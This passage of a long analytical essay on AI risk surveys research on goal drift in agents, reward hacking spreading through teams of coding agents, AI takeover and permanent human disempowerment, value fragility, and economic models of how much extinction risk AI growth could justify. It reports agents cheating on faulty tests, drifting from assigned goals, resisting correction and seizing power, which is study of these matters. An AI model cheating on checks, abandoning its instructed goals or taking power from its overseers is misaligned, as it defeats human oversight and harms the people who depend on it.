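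*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test under pressure with newer models and found almost no drift in any of them over 30 rounds. But when these models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. Stability was also a drawback when the researchers replaced the goal with its opposite halfway through, because Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept following the old one. Each fund experiment had only ten runs per model, so the exact ranking of models is uncertain.

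Agents can also drift more readily towards some values than others. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout. One rule favoured speed over security, while the code contained comments in favour of security. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. It rarely drifted the other way, from security towards speed. Some agents seem to return to values from their training when instructions conflict with those values, although Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from privacy under similar pressure.

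Agents that imitate people are fairly stable too. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), a study of simulated societies, found that even with the least stable model, only 6.4% of characters changed their values during their conversations, on the stricter of two measures.

### How conduct spreads between agents

Agents that follow their instructions when working alone may stop doing so in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. When agents running gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check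 had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The effect depended heavily on the model. Seeing one accepted cheat raised gpt-5.6-terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Some agents seem to have taken acceptance as permission. Others may have learned a method that worked, since rejecting cheats helped less than one might expect. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

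Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. The cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

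These results complicate the first step of the lock-in argument. The models' conduct went from mostly honest to mostly dishonest while their weights stayed the same, so comparing the files would not have revealed the change. An institution would have to check how its AI systems behaved together as well as what it had stored. But restarting with fresh agents from the original removed most of the effect, which supports another part of the plan.

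Unusual goals can spread between agents, just as cheating can. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind Viruses* that one agent with a passion for whale conservation could win over others that were supposed to be writing software together. Harmful goals spread less well, and a short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board that agents shared. The agents most likely to find the board were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have mainly encouraged a tendency they already had.

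### Why instability doesn't favour human goals

If agents' goals keep changing, any set of goals can be lost, including human ones. Suppose AI agents control a region and start with human goals. Each century, there is a 10% chance that they switch to one of 100 goals at random, only one of which is human. The chance that they have human goals is about 36% after 1,000 years and about 1% after 10,000 years. If they had started with alien goals, the chance that they have human goals would have risen from zero to about 1% over the same 10,000 years.

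Changes in agents' goals would help people only if something pulled those goals towards human ones. For now, people do this by retraining models, rewriting instructions and switching agents off. This would become harder as people lost control of companies and governments. Other pressures on agents' goals would remain, such as competition that rewards growth, but these have no particular connection to what people want. Drift could also undo arrangements that protect people. A promise to reserve a tenth of all resources for humans would do little for them if the agents enforcing it gradually stopped caring about it.

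This instability may not last. An agent with long-term goals has good reason to keep those goals from changing, and newer models already hold assigned goals better than 2024 models did. If agents learn to stabilize their goals at about the time people lose the ability to correct them, whatever goals the agents have then could last.

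## How much would be lost if AI goals shaped the future

AI agents could permanently control most of the world's resources without killing anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats extinction and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes, because people could survive and even prosper after losing influence over civilisation's direction. For example, ten billion people could live long, comfortable lives on the energy of one star while machines turned the matter around every other star into paper clips. Most of these people would be better off than almost anyone today. They would have lost control over decisions that might one day affect them, but the larger loss might be what the other stars could have supported instead, such as more happy people or new kinds of art.

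Extinction would be much worse for the people who died, but it might make little difference to what happens around other stars. If an asteroid killed everyone, the galaxy might stay empty. But AI agents would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own, as Matthew Barnett points out in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. The long-run loss then depends on how valuable that civilisation would be.

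### From shared goals to cruel ones

Suppose AI agents control a share s of all resources, and each unit they use does v times as much good as it would if people had used it. Compared with a future in which people direct everything, the future is then worth

V = (1 − s) + s × v

The table shows the result when the agents control 90% of resources. The values of v are only illustrations.

| What the agents pursue | v | Value of the future |
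|---|---|---|
| Human goals, more wisely than people would | 1.2 | 118% |
| Human goals, about as well as people would | 1 | 100% |
| Strange aims that people would find partly worthwhile | 0.5 | 55% |
| Mostly empty aims with some good side effects | 0.1 | 19% |
| Paper clips | 0 | 10% |
| Aims that cause great suffering | −0.5 | −35% |

The formula assumes that twice the resources do twice the good, which is false for many human wants. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, more than ten for everyone alive today, and most people would probably have little use for that many. A tiny share of the universe might give someone nearly everything they want if they want a safe home, good company and interesting work. But someone who wants as many happy lives as possible to exist would lose in proportion to the resources used for something else.

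### The case that value is fragile

The best-known argument that v would be close to zero is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI risk, claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. He thinks that if things go right, the future will contain strange beings with pleasures he could never understand, and he doesn't mind that.

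Yudkowsky worries about a mind that has all but one human value. If it lacked boredom, it might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. If it wanted to feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend, but didn't care whether it really had, it might settle for the feelings alone. And if it didn't value experience at all, it might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure that such a mind is possible.

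Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not eventually get bored, because an efficient agent would look for better options only while the search seemed worthwhile, then stick with the best one it had found. People enjoy novelty for its own sake because of how they happened to evolve, and a mind without that taste would have no reason to acquire it.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a similar example, in which an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. The AI may understand that nobody wanted this, but it has found an easy way to achieve its goal, which left out everything that makes smiles worth having.

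If an agent's goals omit one thing that matters, all the value can be lost. Suppose a good life needs both pleasure and novelty, and its value is the square root of the product of the two amounts. With 100 units of resources, the best plan is to put 50 into each, which gives a value of 50. An agent that cares only about pleasure puts all 100 into it, which leaves no novelty and gives a value of zero.

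*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* represents the value of the future as a product of many factors. With ten factors and a score of 90% on each, the future would achieve only 35% of its potential. With nine perfect scores and one score of 1%, it would achieve 1%. If value were an average of the factors instead, the second future would still score 90%. The argument therefore depends on whether losing one thing ruins the rest. A future without consciousness would plausibly be worthless, but a future without jokes would be sadder and still have value. Yudkowsky himself says that only some omissions would destroy all of the future's value.

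An agent might also give the missing value some weight. If it spent 10 of its 100 units on novelty, the result would be 60% as good as the best plan, and spending even 1 unit would achieve about 20%. But an agent that gives novelty a small weight might spend nothing on it. If it valued each unit of novelty at a tenth of a unit of pleasure, no matter how much of either it already had, it would spend everything on pleasure.

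*On the fragility of values* describes a kind of error that does little harm. Let U measure how good the world is by human standards, and let W measure some alien aim on a scale from 0 to 1. An AI that maximises U + W will never give up more than 1 point of U, because W can rise by at most 1. If the best worlds score in the thousands on U, people would hardly notice the difference. This works only if the AI has U exactly right, so adding a limited alien aim may be much safer than leaving out a human one.

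### How well people would do

A future shaped by human goals might also lose most of its potential value. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that most achievable value lies in a narrow range of possible futures, and that society would probably reach one of them only by aiming for it. MacAskill once thought that, if humanity survived, the expected value of the future would be less than 1% of what it could be, but he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10% in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025).

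He and his co-author doubt that people would come to agree on what to aim for. Nearly everyone wants health and wealth today, but partly because these help with almost any goal. Small differences in goals could matter more the further people pursue them, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after 10 metres but not after 100 miles. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might eventually want minds in a state of undifferentiated bliss. Someone who cares about people fulfilling their wishes might think those minds have nothing left to wish for.

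The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the argument that value is fragile to differences between people in *An even deeper atheism*, part of his 2024 essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. If slightly wrong goals lead to a worthless future, then one person's goals could lead to a future that is worthless to another. Few people would say this about a future shaped by a stranger from another country, so either value is less fragile than the argument suggests or people resemble one another in the ways that matter most.

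If a future run by people would achieve 7% of its potential and one run by AI would achieve 1%, the AI-run future would lose six-sevenths of what people would have achieved, but only 6% of what was possible. Wiser human decisions could gain far more than that.

Barnett goes further and argues that AI control may be no worse than human control under total utilitarianism, the view that the best future has the most total welfare. Few people are total utilitarians, and he expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their resources on comforts for themselves and their families. He also notes that most people would rather preserve wild habitats than fill them with data centres that could support huge numbers of conscious minds. He finds only weak reasons to think that aligned AI would produce more happiness overall, but he thinks alignment would be good for people alive now, whose preferences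 include staying alive.

The weak point in this argument may be its focus on what most people want. Suppose 1% of human resources went to people who deliberately created happy lives, and each unit they spent produced 1,000 times as much happiness as the same amount of ordinary consumption did as a side effect. That 1% would produce about ten times as much happiness as the other 99%. How much would be lost would then depend mainly on whether a similar minority existed among AI agents, and Barnett's evidence about average human preferences doesn't show whether one would.

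### What AI might inherit from people

Barnett thinks such agents could exist because AI learns from an enormous amount of human writing about what is worth having. He accepts that an AI could learn these ideas without caring about them, but sees little reason to expect AIs to have goals as random as making paper clips.

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares an AI that seized power with a person who did the same. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty in humans, while developers try to reward models for being kind and honest. Davidson therefore expects the average AI to meet human moral standards better than the average person does. But an AI that seized power wouldn't be average, because its training would have failed in at least one important way.

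This selection could reverse the comparison. Suppose people's values have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while AI values have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. If only those with scores below −2 seize power, the people who seize it will average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6.

Davidson doubts that a single threshold describes the danger well. He thinks an agent's willingness to seize power depends more on its respect for rules and other people's rights than on its long-term goals. An AI could lack that respect and still want people to flourish. A person who seized power would probably be unusually self-centred, and might be vengeful or sadistic. He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

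He is most unsure about how developers will train future agents. If these agents spend most of their training on automated practice tasks, they may come to value well-organised code or steady progress for its own sake. He thinks they might then waste large parts of the future but still create a lot that people would value. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* replied that several people there had already considered the question and concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation. Neither side has much evidence about agents capable of taking over, so both conclusions are mostly guesses about how training will change.

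### Successors people might welcome

In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Christiano asked which AI systems would be good successors, meaning systems that people could be glad to see take over even if those systems didn't try to help them. He considered an implausible plan in which researchers simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation, check whether its members seem kind, and then let them run the real world. Although nobody would have aligned these simulated people with anything, they might have friendships, arguments and ambitions of their own, and their future might be well worth having.

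Christiano didn't think this was a reason to be happy with whatever an AI wants. In a passage that Barnett quotes, he suggests that optimists think of AI as humanity's children, when they could just as accurately think of it as a corporation. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising profit, and it is far from obvious that this would be good.

Robin Hanson takes the comparison with children more seriously. He argues that AI would descend from human civilisation, and that people's biological descendants will also hold values their ancestors would find strange or shocking. On this view, much of the fear of AI is a fear of change. A devout farmer from 1500 might be horrified by a modern city, but few people today think he should have been able to prevent it.

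The comparison has limits, because children inherit human brains and grow up among people, which keeps their values within a fairly familiar range. An AI's values could start outside that range, though the values of human descendants might not stay within it either. Forethought expects that some people may eventually copy their minds into computers and redesign them, and their values could then change as much as an AI's.

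Carlsmith tries to combine openness to unfamiliar minds with caution about them. In his essay series, he discusses Timothy Treadwell, who spent many summers living among grizzly bears in Alaska and treated them as friends until one killed him. The bears may have deserved Treadwell's respect even though trusting them was a mistake. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith says that if AIs have strange, alien drives, it is extremely dangerous to rely on them to turn down opportunities for power over people. The Trajectory, a podcast that interviewed him, describes his idea of a worthy successor as a civilisation that grows wiser, with AI helping people to think more clearly rather than replacing them.

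Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI once it is aligned, thoroughly tested and willing to change its mind about ethics. He guesses that a compromise between reasonable moral views would be worth less than 10% of the best possible future, and that a world with no moral direction, which he expects from human control, would be worth less than 10% of the compromise. By these guesses, a future under human control would be worth less than 1% of the best possible one.

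He is as worried as anyone about AI that only maximises profit, so his argument supports a particular kind of AI successor. It also assumes that AI can find better answers to moral questions. If no correct answers exist, he would have the AI act on a compromise among the views people would hold after careful thought. That would bring back much of the original problem of learning what people value.

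### Happy machines with empty aims

Consciousness affects the value of an AI-run future, but it doesn't settle whether the AI's goals are worthwhile. If an AI felt deep satisfaction whenever it made a paper clip, its happiness could matter morally even though paper clips don't. An AI that built hospitals and concert halls for people would be doing valuable work even if it felt nothing and so had no welfare of its own.

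Barnett thinks advanced AI may well be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in each, it may not be rare. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which a machine could do too. He compares the happy paper-clip maker to a person who enjoys owning a luxury watch. The owner's satisfaction counts even though the watch isn't important in itself.

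Even so, such an AI might create very little happiness. If it used 1% of its resources to run conscious minds and turned the rest into paper clips, 99% would contribute nothing to anyone's welfare. A participant in the discussion of *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* similarly points out that a single dominant AI could be conscious itself and still waste nearly all its resources. An AI that wanted to create happy minds would put far more resources into them. For anyone who wants as much happiness as possible, an AI's goals may therefore matter more than whether it is conscious.

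People with other moral views would judge the loss differently. Preference utilitarians care about whether beings get what they want, and some would count the wishes of an AI that felt nothing. They could see value in such an AI fulfilling its wish to make paper clips. Someone who values human culture for its own sake might regret its loss even if the AIs were blissful.

If AI can be conscious, it may also be able to suffer. Brian Tomasik gives priority to preventing suffering, and in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, he warns that an AI that took control might not care about the suffering of weaker creatures. It could cause suffering without being cruel. Pain helps animals avoid damage, and an AI might build billions of worker robots with something similar because that was the most efficient way to control them. Tomasik leaves open whether this future would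 contain more suffering than one run by people, who already keep billions of animals in factory farms and could treat conscious machines just as badly.

Concern for AI welfare can also make alignment harder. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that it would be extremely difficult to avoid both creating dangerous AI and mistreating AI that deserves moral consideration. Retraining an AI until it wants what people want may be harmless if it feels nothing, but could resemble brainwashing if it has interests of its own.

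### What bargaining could save

People and AI agents might both do well if they cared about different things. Forethought gives the example of two human groups, one that wants a pleasant, familiar kind of society and one that wants as much total welfare as possible. The first could take the Milky Way and the second all the other reachable galaxies, and each would get almost everything it wanted.

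Suppose people care mostly about nearby stars, because they want to live together, while an AI agent wants computing power and doesn't mind where that power is located. The table shows how many points each side gives to each region.

| Region | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby stars | 90 | 10 |
| Distant galaxies | 10 | 90 |

If each side starts with half of both regions, each has 50 points. If people swap their half of the distant galaxies for the agent's half of the nearby stars, each side has 90.

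People could also gain from trade if they started with much less. With 5% of each region, they would have 5 points and the agent would have 95. They could offer their distant galaxies for another 45% of the nearby stars, since each is worth 4.5 points to the agent. People would then have 45 points, and the agent would still have 95. If people asked for slightly less, both sides would be better off. But people with no resources would have nothing to offer, and would depend on the agent caring about them or keeping an earlier promise.

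Such bargains are more likely if AI gains influence the way Barnett expects. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he expects unaligned AI to join society and campaign for legal rights rather than overthrow governments by force. If people kept their property during that process, they would still have something to trade. Forethought adds that very capable AI could make contracts almost impossible to break, which would help two sides that didn't trust each other.

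Two groups with different goals can sometimes both benefit from the same resources. If one values only pleasure and the other values wisdom, they could create minds that are both blissful and wise. Similar goals can be harder to reconcile. Two groups that each want the whole universe to worship their own god agree that worship is what matters, but they have very little to trade. People and an AI would also have very little to trade if people wanted as many happy minds as possible, the AI wanted as many paper clips as possible, and each had a use for every atom.

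The same differences also make threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless a person who does care hands over her resources. If she gives in, the resources go to something she doesn't value, and if she refuses, the animals may suffer. If a unit of resources can do ten times as much harm as good, using one-eleventh of all resources to carry out threats would cancel all the good done with the rest. Forethought isn't sure that everyone would accept laws against such threats, or that the laws would last. Even threats that nobody carried out could do lasting damage, because people who refused to make them could lose most of their resources to those who did.

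## How much risk the economic gains justify

If AI could make people much richer and healthier, it might be worth accepting some risk of catastrophe, and economists have tried to calculate how much. In *The AI Dilemma*, Stanford economist Jones (2024) asks how large a chance of human extinction people should accept in exchange for much faster growth. He doesn't try to estimate the real risk, and he admits that the annual risks he uses are made up. His two models are useful because they show which assumptions the answer depends on.

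### What a year of life is worth

The calculation starts from what people will pay for a lower risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. American government agencies use a similar figure. Jones divides this by the 40 more years a 40-year-old might live, which values a year of life at $250,000. That is about six times average annual consumption, which he puts at about $40,000 per person.

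Life is worth more than the consumption in it because people spend their first few thousand dollars a year on food and shelter, and their last few thousand on things they could easily do without. Economists use gamma (γ) to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When someone's consumption doubles, another dollar becomes worth half as much to them if gamma is 1, a quarter if gamma is 2, and an eighth if gamma is 3.

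With a gamma of 1, welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. With a gamma of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so welfare approaches a ceiling. The table shows the welfare from one year of life, on a scale where death is 0 and a year at today's average consumption is 6.

| Consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
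|---|---|---|---|
| Today's average | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Ten times as much | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7 | 6.5 |

With a gamma of 2, someone with unlimited wealth would be only a sixth better off than the average American is now.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year it runs, but each year also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society decides in advance how long to run it. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount for ever. If AI runs for T years, expected welfare is proportional to

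e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

where δ is the annual risk, g is the growth rate, c₀ is today's consumption and u is the welfare it brings. The first part is the chance of surviving, and the second is how well off the survivors are.

Running AI for one more year adds 10% to consumption in every future year. It also brings a 1% chance of losing all those years, each of which is worth six years of consumption, so the expected loss is 6%. The gain is larger, and AI should keep running. But as people get richer, another 10% of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. Society should stop when

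v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that means stopping when v reaches 10.

| Gamma | Years AI runs | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility (a gamma of 1), consumption must grow 55-fold to raise v from 6 to 10. With a gamma of 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today, so a 57% increase in consumption is enough.

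In the model, even the gamble with a 33% risk raises expected welfare only modestly. A two-thirds chance of a welfare level of 10 gives an expected level of about 6.7, compared with a certain 6 today.

If the annual risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than 5 years of consumption, so AI should not run at all, whatever gamma is. This result depends on the estimate of consumption. In a later paper, Jones puts consumption at $56,000, which would make a year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption. AI should then run for about five years with logarithmic utility, or for just under one year with a gamma of 2.

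The rule also implies that rich and poor people should disagree about how much risk to accept. With a gamma of 2, someone who can spend half as much as the average person values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, and would want AI to run even at a 2% annual risk. Someone who can spend twice the average values it at 13 years of consumption, and would refuse even at a 1% annual risk.

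People would probably keep getting richer without AI, which weakens the case for running it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds 2% annual growth when AI is off and spreads the risk over time. With logarithmic utility and a 1% annual risk, the optimal time to run AI falls from nearly 40 years to 15. With a risk-aversion parameter (gamma) of 2 and ordinary discount rates, the same change means AI should never run.

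The danger may also arrive before 10% growth does. In his 2026 essay on weak links, Jones points out that tasks AI can't do will delay its benefits, but that damaging a single essential link can cause a disaster. An AI that was superhuman only at programming could help someone hack a virology laboratory. If AI raised growth to just 5% while carrying a 1% annual risk, under the first model it would again be better not to run it.

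### Why longer lives count for more than unlimited wealth

In the second model, society either adopts AI permanently or never uses it. Adoption carries a single, immediate chance δ of extinction. If people survive, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. Adoption is worthwhile if

U₀ < (1 − δ) × U_AI

where U₀ is total expected welfare without AI and U_AI is total welfare if AI goes well. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − U₀/U_AI. With a gamma of 2, Jones's assumptions give about 325 for U₀ and 342 for U_AI, so the limit is 4.9%.

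He then considers AI that also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table compares this with AI that makes consumption unlimited the moment it arrives.

| Gamma | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

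With a gamma of 2, unlimited consumption raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, while halving mortality raises it by 24. Without AI, growth of 2% a year would already bring average welfare to about 6.5 points per year of life, after discounting. Unlimited consumption would raise this to 7, which is less than 8% higher. Halving mortality increases the total number of years, after discounting, by a third, and each added year is worth nearly 7 points. Even if AI didn't increase growth at all, halving mortality would justify a risk of about 26%.

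Longer lives directly offset the risk of extinction because both affect life expectancy. If nobody discounted the future, a 50% chance of living 200 years would be as good as living 100 years for certain.

The 29% limit on acceptable risk assumes that medicine would make no progress without AI. If other research would eventually cut mortality to 0.75%, and the calculation uses that rate from the start, the limit falls to about 18%. The limit would also be lower, at about 21%, if AI raised life expectancy to 150 years, as Amodei forecasts, instead of 200.

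The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases, but Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

Another simplification is that everyone shares the gains equally. Suppose AI raised growth to 10% for a tenth of the population, while everyone else stayed at 2% and faced the same risk of death. With a gamma of 2 and no change in mortality, the acceptable risk would fall from 4.9% to about 0.5%. Longer lives would change this only if the treatments reached most people.

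### A model that accepts far less risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious conclusion. P(doom) is the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe. They assume that growth can reach 30% a year only if AI takes over the most important decisions, because slow human decision-makers would hold the economy back, and that growth otherwise stays at 1.75%. They also assume that if the AI is misaligned, everyone dies immediately.

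With a gamma of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the paper finds that society should accept this gamble only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. That limit is lower than the 0.38% estimate it lists for superforecasters (forecasters with very good track records), which is among the lowest it cites. With logarithmic utility, the limit rises to 45%.

Growiec and Prettner also consider dangers that arrive later, such as an AI that begins with good aims but resists correction when people discover a mistake in them. If extinction were certain but delayed, adopting AI would be justified in their baseline case only if people had at least 196 years first. If the danger instead kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, adopting AI would essentially never be justified.

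Much of the difference between their 0.28% and Jones's 4.9% comes from the value they place on life. They treat living at bare subsistence as equal in welfare to death, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. This makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model, and means that people already have more than 99% of the welfare that unlimited wealth could give them. Replacing 430 with Jones's 6, and changing nothing else, would raise the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

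They call their findings robust because they hold for many growth rates, discount rates and values of gamma above 1. But those tests don't vary the starting level of consumption, which matters at least as much. Their argument that some dangers could appear decades after adoption doesn't depend on that starting level.

### Adopting AI gradually

Society can use AI in some sectors and not others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study an economy that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time and learn whether it is dangerous. In their main example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will eventually reveal the technology to be harmful. If so, the disaster comes after 20 years on average. The harm to each sector using the technology is one to five times what that sector produces, and half of these sectors can't switch back.

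Every year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe. After 20 such years, the estimated chance of a disaster falls from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best policy is to start where the harm would be smallest and expand as confidence grows.

If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60. Faster growth justifies slower adoption because the technology's capacity for harm grows with its productivity. At a discount rate of 4%, permanent harm that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times its first-year amount, compared with 500 times for harm that grows by 3.8%. The benefits of a safe technology grow too, but waiting a few years loses only a small part of them. If the harm is smaller than what the technology produces,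 faster growth justifies faster adoption.

The exact timetable is of little use for judging an AI that raises growth to 10%. Acemoglu and Lensman leave out diminishing returns to consumption, so their calculation works only if growth stays below the discount rate. Otherwise, the calculated value of the future is infinite.

They also assume that society learns equally fast whether or not it uses the technology, and that people will recognise a disaster when it happens. The second assumption might fail for gradual disempowerment. If companies and governments slowly stopped depending on people, 20 years without an obvious disaster could make everyone more confident that the technology was safe while the damage was becoming permanent.

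Private companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. A social media company, for example, might profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy. A tax at the same rate in every sector would slow adoption but couldn't change which sectors went first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

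### How much to spend on reducing the risk

If companies are going to develop AI anyway, it is more practical to ask how much to spend on making it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) begins with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit the spread of a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000).

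That is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk, and real spending might remove only part of it. In Jones's main example, there is a 1% chance of extinction after ten years, and spending can eliminate at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. He calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount to spend each year averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of them, it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

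These percentages seem too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but reducing the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 draft appears to measure spending in decades of income but the value of life in single years of consumption. With both in the same units, the first dollar spent in the main example would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend would be zero. If the risk were 5% instead of 1%, the first dollar would buy about $2 worth. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

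The case for smaller budgets is stronger. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), a talk to the Public Affairs Council, Jones said it was easy to justify spending $100 billion. That is about $300 per American, so it would pay for itself if it reduced each American's chance of dying by 0.003 percentage points. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Spending has grown since, but because so little had been done before, the next few billion dollars could achieve much more per dollar than Jones's formula implies.

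Growiec and Prettner's own estimate of what society should pay is far larger. With logarithmic utility, they find that removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year forever. Growth of 30% a year would bring consumption back to today's level in about seven years, so the sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds. But the estimate assumes that the money would eliminate the risk completely.

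These arguments for spending don't require concern for distant generations. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. AI companies have less reason to pay because most of the people they put at risk are neither their owners nor their customers. Jones suggests that governments could tax AI chips to fund safety research.

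### If the catastrophe leaves people alive

Jones's models measure the loss from people dying, but AI agents could take control of most of the world's resources and leave people alive, perhaps even rich. Growiec and Prettner count it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but is permanently and drastically worse off, but the loss they calculate is from extinction.

Jones's one-time condition can be adapted to a catastrophe that people survive. Suppose that if AI goes wrong, survivors keep a share k of the welfare they would have had without it. Using AI is then worthwhile if

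U₀ < (1 − δ) × U_AI + δ × k × U₀

and the highest acceptable risk becomes

δ* = (U_AI − U₀) / (U_AI − k × U₀)

When k is zero, this is Jones's original condition. The table shows the results for a gamma of 2.

| Share of welfare survivors keep | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (extinction) | 4.9% | 29% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 45% |
| 90% | 34% | 80% |
| 100% | Any risk | Any risk |

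If a catastrophe leaves survivors with half their former welfare instead of killing everyone, the risk that growth alone justifies rises from 4.9% to 9.3%. People gain about 17 units of welfare (342 − 325) if AI goes well. Compared with that outcome, they would lose 342 units in an extinction but only about 180 in a catastrophe that left survivors with 162, so they can accept almost twice the risk for the same gain. Half the welfare would still mean severe poverty by today's standards. With a gamma of 2, someone at the current average would have to lose three-quarters of her consumption to halve her welfare.

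The last row is harder to accept. If people would be as comfortable after losing control as they would have been without AI, the formula puts no limit on the risk. The ten billion people living well around one star, while machines turn everything else into paper clips, might even be better off than they would have been without AI, so the formula would count no loss.

U₀ could also include what humanity could eventually have done with the other stars. If people could still have reached those stars later without this AI, losing them might leave only 1% of U₀. With the other numbers unchanged, the acceptable risk from growth would then return to about 4.9%, almost the same as for extinction. So k depends on whether the calculation counts only people's comfort or also what they could have built.

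*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a formal definition of catastrophe that doesn't require anyone to die. It compares an AI agent's results with the value people would have had if nobody had deployed the agent, and with a future unrelated to human preferences. The second is typically far worse because it undoes the benefits of past human work. Under this definition too, an AI that made people richer while taking most of the universe might not count as catastrophic, unless the comparison included what people would have done with the universe themselves.

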